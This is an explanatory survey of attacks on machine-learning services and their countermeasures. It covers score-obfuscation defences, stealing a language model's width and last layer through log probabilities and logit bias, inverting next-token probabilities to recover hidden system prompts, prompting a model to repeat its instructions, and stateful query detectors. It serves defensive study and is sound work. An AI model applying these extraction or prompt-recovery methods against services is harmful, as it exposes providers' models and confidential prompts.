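*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports the attack success rates in the table. They come from the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, with 1,000 queries per image.

| Defence | Square Attack, Euclidean limit | Square Attack, limit per value | Bandits, limit per value | BruSLeAttack | Accuracy lost |
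|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 79.8% | – |
| Noise on logits | 21.0% | 64.1% | 47.7% | 68.6% | 0.6% |
| Random logit scaling | 12.8% | 47.3% | 25.1% | 51.8% | 0% |
| AAA-sine | 9.8% | 43.4% | 38.1% | 66.8% | 0.1% |
| Gradient Confusion | 4.2% | 30.7% | 28.1% | 38.6% | 0% |

Gradient Confusion did best in three of the four columns. Its advantage was less consistent on ImageNet. On the ViT-B/16 model, Square Attack with a limit per value succeeded on 33.8% of images against Gradient Confusion and on 26.7% against AAA-sine.

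The few attacks that beat Gradient Confusion on CIFAR-10 usually did so within a few queries. Under the Euclidean limit, Square Attack's successes took 21 queries on average, compared with 466 without a defence. Square Attack begins with large changes, so it probably fooled the model on these images before using much information from the scores.

It isn't clear why the defence works so well. If it completely reversed the slope, the attacker's direction would be 180° from the true one. But on ten ImageNet photographs, the researchers measured average deviations of about 25° to 84° per photograph, many of them near 50°. On CIFAR-10, the average was about 25° to 28°. An attacker whose direction is off by 50° is still moving mostly the right way, and NES succeeds on undefended models with estimates nearly at right angles to the best direction.

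The paper's theory partly explains the results. For very small steps, the probability that a random search misjudges a change is at least the angle divided by 180°, which is about 28% for an angle of 50°. That slows a search but shouldn't stop it. The errors may also reinforce each other, because the false scores mislead the attacker consistently, whereas random noise averages out. The researchers say their measurements help explain the results but don't prove the cause.

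### How strong were the adaptive tests?

The same paper tested three of the defences against averaging and Pendulum, each combined with Square Attack on ViT-B/16.

| Defence | Success with averaging | Success with Pendulum | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Gradient Confusion has the lowest figure in the last column, but each of its rivals did better against one of the two attacks. More importantly, Gradient Confusion has not yet been tested against an attack designed for it. Averaging can't help against a defence that returns the same scores every time, and it wastes nine queries out of ten. Pendulum was designed to counter AAA's waves. If the adaptive tests used the limit per value, as seems likely, both attacks succeeded less often than the ordinary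 Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of images.

A researcher designing an attack on Gradient Confusion could start with the scores that it only rescales. On ImageNet, it multiplies 980 of the 1,000 scores by the same factor, so the ratios between them remain exact. These ratios don't directly reveal the gap between the top two classes, but they could help an attacker train a surrogate model.

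The results also come from people with an interest in the outcome. The developers of each defence ran the tests in the paper that introduced it, and AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh co-wrote both the random scaling and Gradient Confusion papers. The figures may still be right, but the history of AAA is a reason for caution. AAA resisted adaptive attacks in its developers' tests. Four years later, the developers of a rival defence found an adaptive attack that succeeded against it.

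Label-only attacks work as well against random scaling, AAA and Gradient Confusion as against an undefended model, because these defenses aren't meant to change the label. Chen and colleagues considered this a minor problem in 2022 because label-only attacks needed thousands of queries. Newer ones, such as GuidedRay, are designed to succeed with far fewer. Transfer attacks also remain possible.

### What the changes do to calibration

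Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence score, compare the average score in each group with the share of answers that were right, and average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If a model gives 100 answers a score of about 0.9 and gets 80 of them right, that group's difference is about 10 percentage points.

The next table shows calibration errors for a CIFAR-10 model, from *Random Logit Scaling*, and the average total change in scores on ImageNet, from the Gradient Confusion paper.

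| Defence | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Average change in scores, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0 |
| Input noise of 0.01 | 3.0% | 0.11 |
| Noise on logits | 2.6% | 0.26 |
| Random logit scaling | 4.0% | 0.33 |
| AAA-sine | 2.2% | 0.28 |
| Gradient Confusion | – | 0.58 |

Gradient Confusion changed the scores most. Its average total change of 0.58 means the defence moved 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others in a typical answer. This average is above the researchers' limit of 0.5, probably because the service rescales the scores after solving the problem. The paper's main results don't include a calibration error, which is a serious omission for a defence meant to keep scores useful.

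Random scaling usually makes the model's confidence scores too high, because about 95% of multipliers between 0.5 and 10 are above 1. For the scan that a two-class model labelled "benign" with a confidence score of 0.55, a multiplier of 5 raises the score to 0.73, and a multiplier of 10 raises it to 0.88. A doctor who would have ordered another test at 0.55 might not do so at 0.88. The researchers say that services whose customers depend on accurate scores may need extra calibration or a different range of multipliers.

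AAA is the only method here designed to improve calibration. In its developers' tests, it reduced calibration error from 3.5% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.4% to 4.3% on one ImageNet model. Much of the improvement probably comes from temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one fixed number. AAA uses temperature scaling to set the top score it aims for, but a provider could also apply the correction on its own, without misleading anyone.

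Calibration error can be low even when scores are badly wrong in the cases that matter most. The CIFAR-10 model is right about 95% of the time, and it gives most images a score close to 1. If a defence shifted the scores of the most doubtful 5% of images by 30 percentage points and left the rest unchanged, the calibration error would rise by at most 1.5 points. The measure also uses only the top score for each image. A provider should check the doubtful cases separately, and test whether customers who use the altered scores still pick the right cases for review.

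### False scores against membership inference and copying

*MemGuard* (2019) protects training data from membership inference by adding a carefully chosen change to a list of scores, turning it into an adversarial input for the classifier that the attacker uses to guess membership. It makes the change with a calculated probability and mathematically guarantees a limit on how much usefulness the scores lose.

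The paper reports that MemGuard was effective and outperformed earlier defences. But a service doesn't have access to the attacker's classifier, so it has to rely on changes to the scores that fool a similar one. The tests also predate LiRA and the stricter measure introduced with it. MemGuard can't stop the label-only version of the attack as long as the service returns the true label.

False scores can also spoil an attacker's copy of the model, an approach known as prediction poisoning. Suppose the spammer tries to calculate the weights of the two-feature filter from the reversed log-odds in the earlier table, which were 1.5, 1.3 and 1.6. The three equations give weights of −2 and 1 and a constant of 3, instead of the true values of 2, −1 and 0. The copy would label the most obvious spam as ordinary mail. But the spammer could discover the mistake by sending one such message to the real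 filter, which would still label it "spam".

Attackers can avoid the false scores by training a surrogate on labels alone, though they usually need more queries. A 2020 paper introduced prediction poisoning for neural networks, and a 2022 attack copies models using only labels and none of the owner's data (both are cited in *FDINet*, 2023). It is hard to judge from the literature how much protection poisoning gives in practice. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, found no earlier work that compared the defences comprehensively. A useful comparison would give the attacker a fixed query budget and measure the best copy they could make from the false scores, from the labels alone and from both together.

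## What do language-model services reveal, and what have providers withdrawn?

A language model is a classifier with a very large number of classes. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo has about 100,000. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, the service picks a token, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text.

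Each response therefore involves far more numbers than a mail filter's three scores. Researchers have used these numbers to work out the size of commercial models and, in tests on open models, to reconstruct hidden prompts. Providers have since restricted access to the numbers. Some also hide most of the text their newer models write before answering.

### Log probabilities and logit bias

Some services return the logarithm of each chosen token's probability, often with those of a few other likely tokens. Suppose a developer builds a mail filter by asking a language model to answer "spam" or "ordinary". If the model gives "spam" a probability of 0.82, the log probability is −0.20, and the developer can use it as a confidence score. A developer posting on OpenAI's forum in January 2026 (*GPT-5.1/5.2*) wanted log probabilities for this purpose.

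Logit bias is a setting that raises or lowers the logits of chosen tokens. If the developer adds $b_i$ to the logit $z_i$ of each token $i$, the probabilities become

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + b_j}}$$

In early 2024, OpenAI let users apply biases between −100 and 100 to up to 300 tokens. A bias of −100 in effect bans a token. Setting a bias of 100 on both "spam" and "ordinary" restricts the model's replies to those two words. Developers also use biases to keep output in a fixed format or to imitate the effect of further training.

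An attacker can combine the two features to find the logit of any token, even if the service returns log probabilities only for the five most likely ones. Suppose the attacker adds a bias of 20 to an unlikely token $i$, which pushes it into the top five. The service returns a log probability $y_i$ of −0.0003 for that token and $y_r$ of −8.0003 for token $r$, which was the most likely one before the change. The difference between their original logits is

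$$z_i - z_r = (y_i - y_r) - 20 = 8 - 20 = -12$$

Without the bias, token $i$ was about 0.000006 times as likely as token $r$, so it would not have appeared in the list. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method to recover four logits per query in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). At that rate, recovering a full set of 100,000 logits takes 25,000 queries.

Removing log probabilities slows this attack but doesn't stop it. The attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the smallest bias that works equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest one. Label-only attacks search for a decision boundary in much the same way. The most precise version that Carlini and colleagues tested took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the attack with log probabilities.

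### How logits reveal a model's width

In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of $d$ numbers, called the hidden vector $h$, by a fixed matrix $W$ to get the logits, $z = Wh$. The model's width, $d$, is usually a few thousand, far smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Providers often keep the width secret because it gives a clue to the size of the whole model.

Suppose a model has only five tokens and a width of 2, with the matrix

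$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker can't see these vectors or the matrix, but can see the logits:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Token E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Prompt 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

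The logits for prompt 3 equal those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1. A relationship like this must exist because every list of logits is a mixture of the matrix's two columns. Once the attacker has two lists that aren't multiples of each other, every later list is a mixture of those two. The attacker can therefore find the width by counting the lists that aren't mixtures of earlier ones.

In general, if the columns of $Z$ are lists of logits and the columns of $H$ are the hidden vectors behind them, then

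$$Z = WH, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Z) \le d$$

where the rank is the largest number of columns none of which is a mixture of the others.

The attacker can also use the pattern to fill in missing logits. If a fourth prompt gives token A a logit of 4 and token B a logit of 3, its list must be the sum of the lists for prompts 1 and 2, so the other three logits are 7, 1 and 11.

Log probabilities work just as well, because the gaps between them are the same as the gaps between logits.

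Real lists never fit the pattern exactly because of rounding errors. Researchers therefore compute singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and look for the point where these values drop almost to zero. Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models and came within one of the published width on five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 against a published width of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only that many dimensions.

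The same lists contain the model's last layer in a scrambled form. In the example, the lists for prompts 1 and 2 form a matrix equal to $W$ multiplied by an unknown two-by-two matrix. Extra queries can't determine $W$ exactly, because many combinations of last-layer matrix and hidden vectors produce identical logits.

### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models and confirmed that all five widths they recovered were correct. It asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

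| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimates are for attacks that the researchers chose not to carry out, to protect the models. The number of queries was a bigger obstacle than the cost. Finding the width of a GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million queries, which a provider could notice or block with rate limits.

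In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. They collected nearly 6,000 lists from another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still estimated the width at 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted lists can make a model look wider than it is but never narrower. Since most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about that many for each token.

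That estimate is plausible but far from certain. The raw measurement was more than 12% too high if the true width was 4,096. OpenAI's babbage-002 model has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. The number of parameters is even less certain, because models of the same width can have different numbers of layers.

Neither group thought the leak did much immediate harm. The last layer is a small part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. They were more concerned that an attack could extract exact parameters from a commercial language model at all, since later attacks might build on the method.

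Finlayson and colleagues argued that customers could benefit from the leak. The set of logit lists that a model can produce identifies it almost like a fingerprint. In a test on Pythia, a family of open models, a list from one saved version fell outside the sets for the versions saved just before and after it. A customer could therefore check whether a provider had replaced its model without saying so. The owner of an open model could check whether a company was selling access to it in breach of its licence, although the company might avoid detection by training the model a little further.

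### What OpenAI and Google changed

In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped offering customers log probabilities for every token of their own prompt, a feature that gave an attacker many lists from a single query. After the researchers reported the attack on the last layer, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block it or make it more expensive.

The most reliable defence is to remove logit bias, because Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that could recover full lists of token probabilities without it. Developers would lose a useful tool, but a provider could still let them ban tokens without letting them adjust logits. A milder restriction is to refuse requests that use logit bias and log probabilities together, which Carlini and colleagues estimated would make their attack ten times as expensive.

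A provider can also disguise the width by adding extra dimensions filled with faint random noise. In one test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. However, the disguise wouldn't prevent an attacker from recovering the logits.

Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the number of queries that the remaining methods require, and they doubted that this would be enough. An attacker who has collected about $d$ full lists can calculate each new list from about $d$ of its values, just as two logits were enough in the five-token example. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, that reduces the queries needed for a new list from 20,000 to 800. An attacker could also publish the original lists, which others could use until the provider changed the last layer.

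### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

Many products put a hidden prompt before the user's text, with instructions for the model. The company may consider this prompt a trade secret, or the prompt may contain private information. The next-token probabilities depend on the hidden prompt as well as the user's text, so they contain some information about the hidden prompt.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts. The model's next-token probabilities still differed slightly many words later. Most of the lasting differences were in the probabilities of tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose.

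The researchers then trained a second model to work backwards from probabilities to prompts:

1. They collected 2.33 million prompts, including questions, instructions and system prompts.
2. They gave each prompt to Llama 2 and recorded the probabilities of all 32,000 possible next tokens.
3. They trained a smaller language model, T5, to produce the prompt from those probabilities.

T5 exactly recovered 27% of unseen prompts from the basic version of Llama 2 and 23% from the chat version. A similar model trained on Llama 2's text responses recovered none exactly. Many of the failures had the right subject and structure but the wrong names. For example, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* was recovered as one about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

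The attack needed nearly the whole list of probabilities and worked poorly when the researchers kept only the most likely tokens. Returning a short list is therefore a good defence against this attack, if the attacker can't recover the rest through logit bias.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues improved the attack in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) by using the same pattern that reveals a model's width. A full list of log probabilities can be calculated from about $d$ of them, so their method keeps only that many and can use the lists from many steps of a response instead of just one. The later steps help because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts. In one example, the method could recover the word "afraid" from the prompt once the model had written "fear".

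The table shows how many prompts the attack recovered word for word from the chat version of Llama 2, using 64 steps of each response.

| Type of prompt | Best earlier method | Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Requests for code | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Conversations, some with harmful requests | 6.6% | 13.0% |

These figures overstate the danger to commercial products, because system prompts proved much harder to recover than general instructions. On a scale from 0 to 100, based on how many tokens in each attempt matched the original, the attack scored 89 on general instructions but only 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised those scores to 51 and 44.

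The attacker also needs a great deal of data from the target. The researchers could run Llama 2 themselves, so they could easily record 16 steps for each of 2 million prompts. On a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, each step would require about 4,600 log probabilities. At four log probabilities per query, collecting the same training data would take about 37 billion queries. An attacker could train on an open model instead, but the method transferred poorly. When trained on Llama 2 and used on a Mistral model, it did worse than an earlier attack that used only text.

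Nazir and colleagues say that a provider can block their attack by removing logit bias. Even if a provider hides the numbers, the response itself may reveal the prompt. The simplest attack is to ask the model to repeat its instructions. The best of 20 such requests recovered 61.5% of code prompts from the basic version of Llama 2, more than the new method did, but none worked on the chat version.

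Other researchers train models to infer the prompt from ordinary responses. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers an attacker who sends many queries to a web service and infers its system prompt from the responses. *PTP* (2026) describes a model trained to predict text backwards, one token at a time, so that it can work back from a response to the prompt.

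### Visible reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can reveal more than a confidence score. A spammer who read "borderline, but probably spam because of the link" in a mail filter's reasoning would know that the message was close to getting through and what to change.

OpenAI shows customers only a summary of its models' reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, it does so for safety. A provider also has a commercial motive, because a competitor could train a model on the full reasoning. For developers who don't want OpenAI to store their conversations, the company also offers the reasoning in encrypted form.

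There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning is useful for training other models. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on the reasoning and answers of R1, its large reasoning model. They solved many more mathematics problems than the models DeepSeek had started from. But DeepSeek owned R1 and had unlimited access to its output, so an outsider might find it much harder to copy a model through a paid service.

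Summaries probably make copying harder, but an attacker can still train on them and on the final answers. The 2026 work on model extraction mentioned earlier already assumes a service that returns only text. Researchers could measure how much protection a summary gives by training the same small model on answers alone, on answers with summaries and on answers with full reasoning, and comparing the results.

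When providers replace a model's full reasoning with a summary, users lose a way to check its work. If a model misreads a figure in a contract and reaches the wrong total, the full reasoning may show the mistake, while a summary may leave that step out. Researchers who study how models reason have to rely on summaries, get special access from the provider or use open models such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI released for anyone to run. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the full reasoning of gpt-oss is available, but OpenAI has no plans for now to offer the same for its hosted models. Findings about gpt-oss may not apply to those models.

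### What services return now

OpenAI generally provides log probabilities only for models that don't reason before answering. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a forum user confirms that a request for the 20 most likely tokens works on GPT-4.1 nano, which doesn't reason. Another user reports in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that no reasoning model has returned log probabilities since OpenAI introduced o1-preview. According to the error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't support them. These models generally don't accept logit bias either.

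| OpenAI model | Log probabilities | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | up to 20 per token | none |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off | yes, with exceptions | none |
| Reasoning models | no | summary only |
| gpt-oss, on the user's own computer | all | all |

One developer who wanted a confidence score for labels got log probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. But the service returned an empty list when the developer also used Structured Outputs, a setting that keeps replies in a fixed format. A developer who sorts messages into categories might reasonably want both log probabilities and a fixed format.

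Log probabilities would probably be less useful for a reasoning model. The model has usually reached its answer before it writes "spam", so it may give that token a probability close to 1 even if the case was doubtful.

Among other providers, DeepSeek and xAI return log probabilities, according to *LLM-FACETS*. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's service. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that this interface didn't yet support them, but Google also has its own interface, which may behave differently. Much of this evidence comes from forum posts about particular models, so developers should test the exact model and settings before relying on log probabilities.

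### Asking the model how confident it is

Developers and attackers who can't get log probabilities can prompt the model to state its confidence in words. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) used stated confidence to attack language models that classify text.

Their attack asks the model for several guesses at the label, then asks how confident it is in each one, on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". Each guess earns its class one point, plus one to five more for the stated confidence. The score for class $c$ is its share of the points:

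$$\mu_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the number of points for that class. Suppose the model guesses "spam" four times with high confidence and "ordinary" twice with low confidence. "Spam" gets 20 points and "ordinary" gets 6, so the spam score is about three-quarters.

The attacker then replaces words with synonyms and keeps each change that lowers the score of the current class. The spammer used the same kind of search with exact scores. One of the paper's examples is a positive review that calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". Changing "refreshingly" to "blithely" raised the score for the negative class from 0.13 to 0.33, but the label stayed positive. Changing "look" to "heed" then raised the score to 0.78 and changed the label to negative.

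The researchers tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared their attack with two label-only attacks that also replace words, and the table shows the more successful of the two in each case. The query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Model | Task | Label-only success | Queries | Success with stated confidence | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | film reviews | 9.7% | 83 | 19.7% | 26 |
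| Llama 3 | news topics | 26.7% | 153 | 30.7% | 42 |
| Llama 3 | yes-or-no questions | 29.7% | 20 | 45.7% | 11 |
| Mistral | film reviews | 16.1% | 184 | 17.9% | 25 |
| Mistral | news topics | 26.4% | 77 | 38.3% | 43 |
| Mistral | yes-or-no questions | 31.0% | 21 | 39.3% | 11 |

The attack using stated confidence had a higher success rate in all six rows, even though the confidence had calibration errors of 5 to 15 percentage points. The saving in queries is less certain, because each measurement takes two requests, one for the guesses and one for the confidence. If the paper counts each pair as a single query, the attack needed fewer requests than the method it was compared with in only three rows.

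The success rates also need caution. Both models answered only about 60% of the yes-or-no questions correctly before any attack, so many of their correct answers may have been close to guesses and easy to change. Some of the alterations may also have changed the meaning of the text. A person might well find "a blithely serious heed at young women" less complimentary than the original. The researchers used an automatic similarity measure to reject changes that went too far, but it accepted this one.

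Researchers have also used returned probabilities, and the error figures that services report during fine-tuning, to guide attacks on models' safeguards.

A provider of a general-purpose chatbot would find it hard to block questions about confidence, because honest users have good reasons to ask them. A company that builds a mail filter on a language model can more easily block these and any other questions from spammers by returning only "spam" or "ordinary". A spammer who knew which model the filter used and could guess its prompt could still put the same questions to that model through its public service.

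## How can a service keep useful logs without helping attackers?

A service needs records of its inputs, scores and model versions to detect or investigate attacks, but those records also help an attacker who obtains them. The best compromise is to log in detail but let each person see only the records their work requires.

### What to record

Developers get little guidance on what to log. Some therefore log nothing, while others log so much that the software slows down and faults become harder to trace, according to *Log-related Coding Patterns to Conduct Postmortems of Attacks in Supervised Learning-based Projects* (Bhuiyan and Rahman, 2023). The paper gives the hypothetical example of a medical insurer whose model starts approving claims from people the company doesn't insure. Managers suspect adversarial inputs, but the data scientist can't check because the code that loads the data kept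 no log.

Bhuiyan and Rahman identified 54 code patterns, such as a command that loads training data, that attackers could exploit and developers should therefore log. They found these patterns in 22% of the files they analysed from 278 open-source projects, but this figure doesn't measure how often developers log them.

OWASP suggests that a running service record the time, user or session, input, model version, errors, output and any warnings from detectors. It also recommends recording changes to the system, such as a new model version. Otherwise, an investigator might not know whether a malicious file got through because the attacker changed the file or because the operator changed the model.

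Some countermeasures require a service to log more, such as the noise it added to an input. A service that alters its scores should log both the true score and the one it returned. Anyone who reads that log gets the true scores, so altering the scores no longer protects the model from that reader.

### Why a tamper-evident log isn't a secret one

An intruder may edit a log to hide an attack, and an operator may be tempted to edit one after an expensive mistake. OWASP therefore recommends tamper-evident logging, which lets a reader detect changes. In the version it describes, the service creates a signed receipt for each event:

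1. The service computes a hash of the input, the output and the processing context, such as the model version. Changing any of these would change the hash.
2. The service signs the hash with a secret key.
3. An independent timestamping authority certifies the time, so that whoever holds the key can't backdate the receipt.

The receipt has to cover the input and context because a model can give different outputs for the same input. A signature on the output alone would prove little about how the model produced it.

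Signed receipts don't necessarily show that an entry is missing. A common solution is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, x_i,\, c_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, and $x_i$, $c_i$ and $y_i$ are the input, context and output of event $i$. If someone deletes an entry, the next hash no longer matches.

Signing a log doesn't stop an attacker from reading it and copying the scores, and the copying leaves every signature intact. To keep the scores secret, the service also has to encrypt the log and control who has the key.

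Even a hash can reveal a score. Suppose a customer receives a single hash computed from their file, the model version and the score to three decimals. If the customer knows the file and the version, they can compute the hash for each of the 1,001 possible scores from 0.000 to 1.000 and find the one that matches. The service can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing and keeping that number secret.

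### Who should see each field?

Suppose a company runs a malware scanner on its own servers, and customers upload files to it. One log entry records that the scanner gave a file a score of 0.9137 and labelled it "malicious" because the score was above the 0.90 threshold. The entry also lists feature contributions, which are how much each feature added to the log-odds. Compressed code added 1.9, harmless text subtracted 0.7, and the other features made up the rest.

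An attacker who read this entry would know what to change and by how much. In log-odds, the file's score is 2.36 and the threshold is 2.20, so the attacker needs to lower the score by only 0.16. If the effect of harmless text grows in proportion to its length, adding about a quarter more would get the file through.

The table shows a reasonable way to divide access.

| Field | Customer | Support engineer | Security team |
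|---|---|---|---|
| Label | yes | yes | yes |
| Exact score | no | broad range only | yes |
| Feature contributions | no | no | recalculated when needed |
| Threshold | no | no | yes |
| Model version | yes | yes | yes |
| Input | their own file | with the customer's permission | during an investigation |

The customer mainly needs to know whether to open the file. An "unsure" label can mark doubtful cases. The model version helps the customer understand why the same file got a different label last month. An attacker can also use it to see when earlier findings may be out of date, but this helps much less than knowing the score.

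The support engineer needs enough information to handle complaints about false alarms, but an attacker can file one too. If the engineer explains that harmless text in the file almost got it through, the attacker learns what they could have learned from the log. The engineer should therefore pass disputed files to an analyst and tell the customer only the result.

The security team needs exact scores because a gradual fall in scores over many similar files may indicate an attack. It doesn't need to store feature contributions if it can recalculate them from the file and the archived model. The service should keep files and scores in separate stores with separate keys, because an attacker who obtained both could use them to train a surrogate model.

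Bulk exports need tighter limits than single entries. If the scanner were a logistic regression with 7,000 features, an attacker could calculate all its weights from 7,001 suitable entries with exact scores. A support engineer investigating one complaint has no reason to download that many.

### Debug modes, headers and error messages

Access rules for the main log don't help if the scores also appear elsewhere. A vendor that ships software to customers can leave scores out of the debug mode, or encrypt the debug log so that customers can send it to support but only the vendor can read it. But if the software calculates scores on the customer's machine, someone who reverse-engineers the software can still get them, as in the Cylance case.

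A mail filter can put a label and a reference number in the message header instead of a score. Administrators can then log in and use the number to look up the score. The filter should also remove its headers from mail that leaves the organisation, including bounce messages, because such messages could expose Proofpoint's scores.

An error message such as "confidence 0.897 is below the required 0.900" reveals both the score and the threshold. The service can instead return a general message with a reference number and keep the details in its internal log.

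Operators often use software that searches logs for passwords and keys and removes them. This works poorly for confidence scores, because a score such as 0.9137 looks like any other number. It is safer to list the fields that each log may contain and drop everything else. The service should drop the other fields before writing the entry, since a score that reaches the log may also reach backups and outside companies that store logs.

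OWASP advises keeping logs long enough to support analysis, within legal and contractual limits. A service doesn't need to keep exact scores and ordinary records for the same period, because a detector may need only a few days of scores, while an investigator may need to know months later which model version handled a file. When an investigation begins, the service should stop routinely deleting the relevant entries, a step OWASP calls a forensic hold.

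### Finding attacks in the query history

Most searches for adversarial inputs involve many very similar queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner used this similarity to detect attacks on a service that returns only labels, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). Their detector is "stateful" because it remembers earlier queries.

It uses a neural network $E$ to turn each image into 256 numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. For each new query $x$, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same user and calculates the average distance:

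$$D(x) = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \lVert E(x) - E(x_i) \rVert_2$$

If $D(x)$ is below a threshold, the service flags the query and can close the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone sent them in random order.

The researchers let each attack continue after every detection, as if the attacker had opened a new account. The table shows averages per successful attack.

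| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, labels only | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES with disguised queries | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Attack using a local surrogate | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The first two attacks triggered a detection about every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The last two attacks, which were adaptive, were harder to detect, but the attacker would still have needed dozens of accounts to make one adversarial image.

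Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per query, a customer who sent 1,000 ordinary images would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms occurred at random. A service that closed accounts at the first detection would therefore lose many honest customers.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares queries across all accounts. It first rounds pixel values, so tiny changes disappear. It then uses a secret random value to compute a hash for each short run of pixels, and keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match an earlier fingerprint, Blacklight flags the query. It doesn't store the images, and a million fingerprints take about 2 gigabytes.

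In tests of five attacks on four image-classification tasks, Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, with false-positive rates below 0.1%. Detection usually took two to seven queries, but 19 to 48 for the Boundary Attack. When the service rejected every query that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

On CIFAR-10, 78% to 100% of the same attacks succeeded against the detector built by Chen and colleagues. But that comparison assumed the attacker could keep opening accounts for free. This older detector flags less than 2% of an attack's queries because it clears its history after each detection, and it relies on the cost of new accounts to stop the attacker. Blacklight is clearly better when accounts are free, but the difference would matter less if each account required proof of identity.

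Attackers who know how such detectors work can often evade those that rely on similarity alone, according to later tests reported in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026).

Making a detector stricter catches more attack queries but also flags more honest ones. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) tested Blacklight and a similar detector, PIHA, on large image collections and found this trade-off in every setting. It got worse when the attacker's queries were less alike, because the detector then had to treat less similar images as suspicious.

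Real customers also send similar images. A security camera may produce thousands of nearly identical frames, so tests on varied photographs probably underestimate the false-positive rate for such a customer. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing queries one pair at a time also makes detection unstable.

Lee and colleagues address this by also looking at how scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query partly based on earlier answers, so the scores depend on one another in a way that scores for ordinary camera frames should not. Their detector found up to 100% of attacks with a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for another leading detector. A 6% rate would still be too high for closing accounts automatically, but the detector could help analysts decide which accounts to examine first. A service that returns only labels therefore has a reason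 to keep exact scores in its internal log.

These detectors were designed for images. A malware scanner would need its own measure of similarity, because two files can behave alike even if their contents look very different.

### What a refusal tells the attacker

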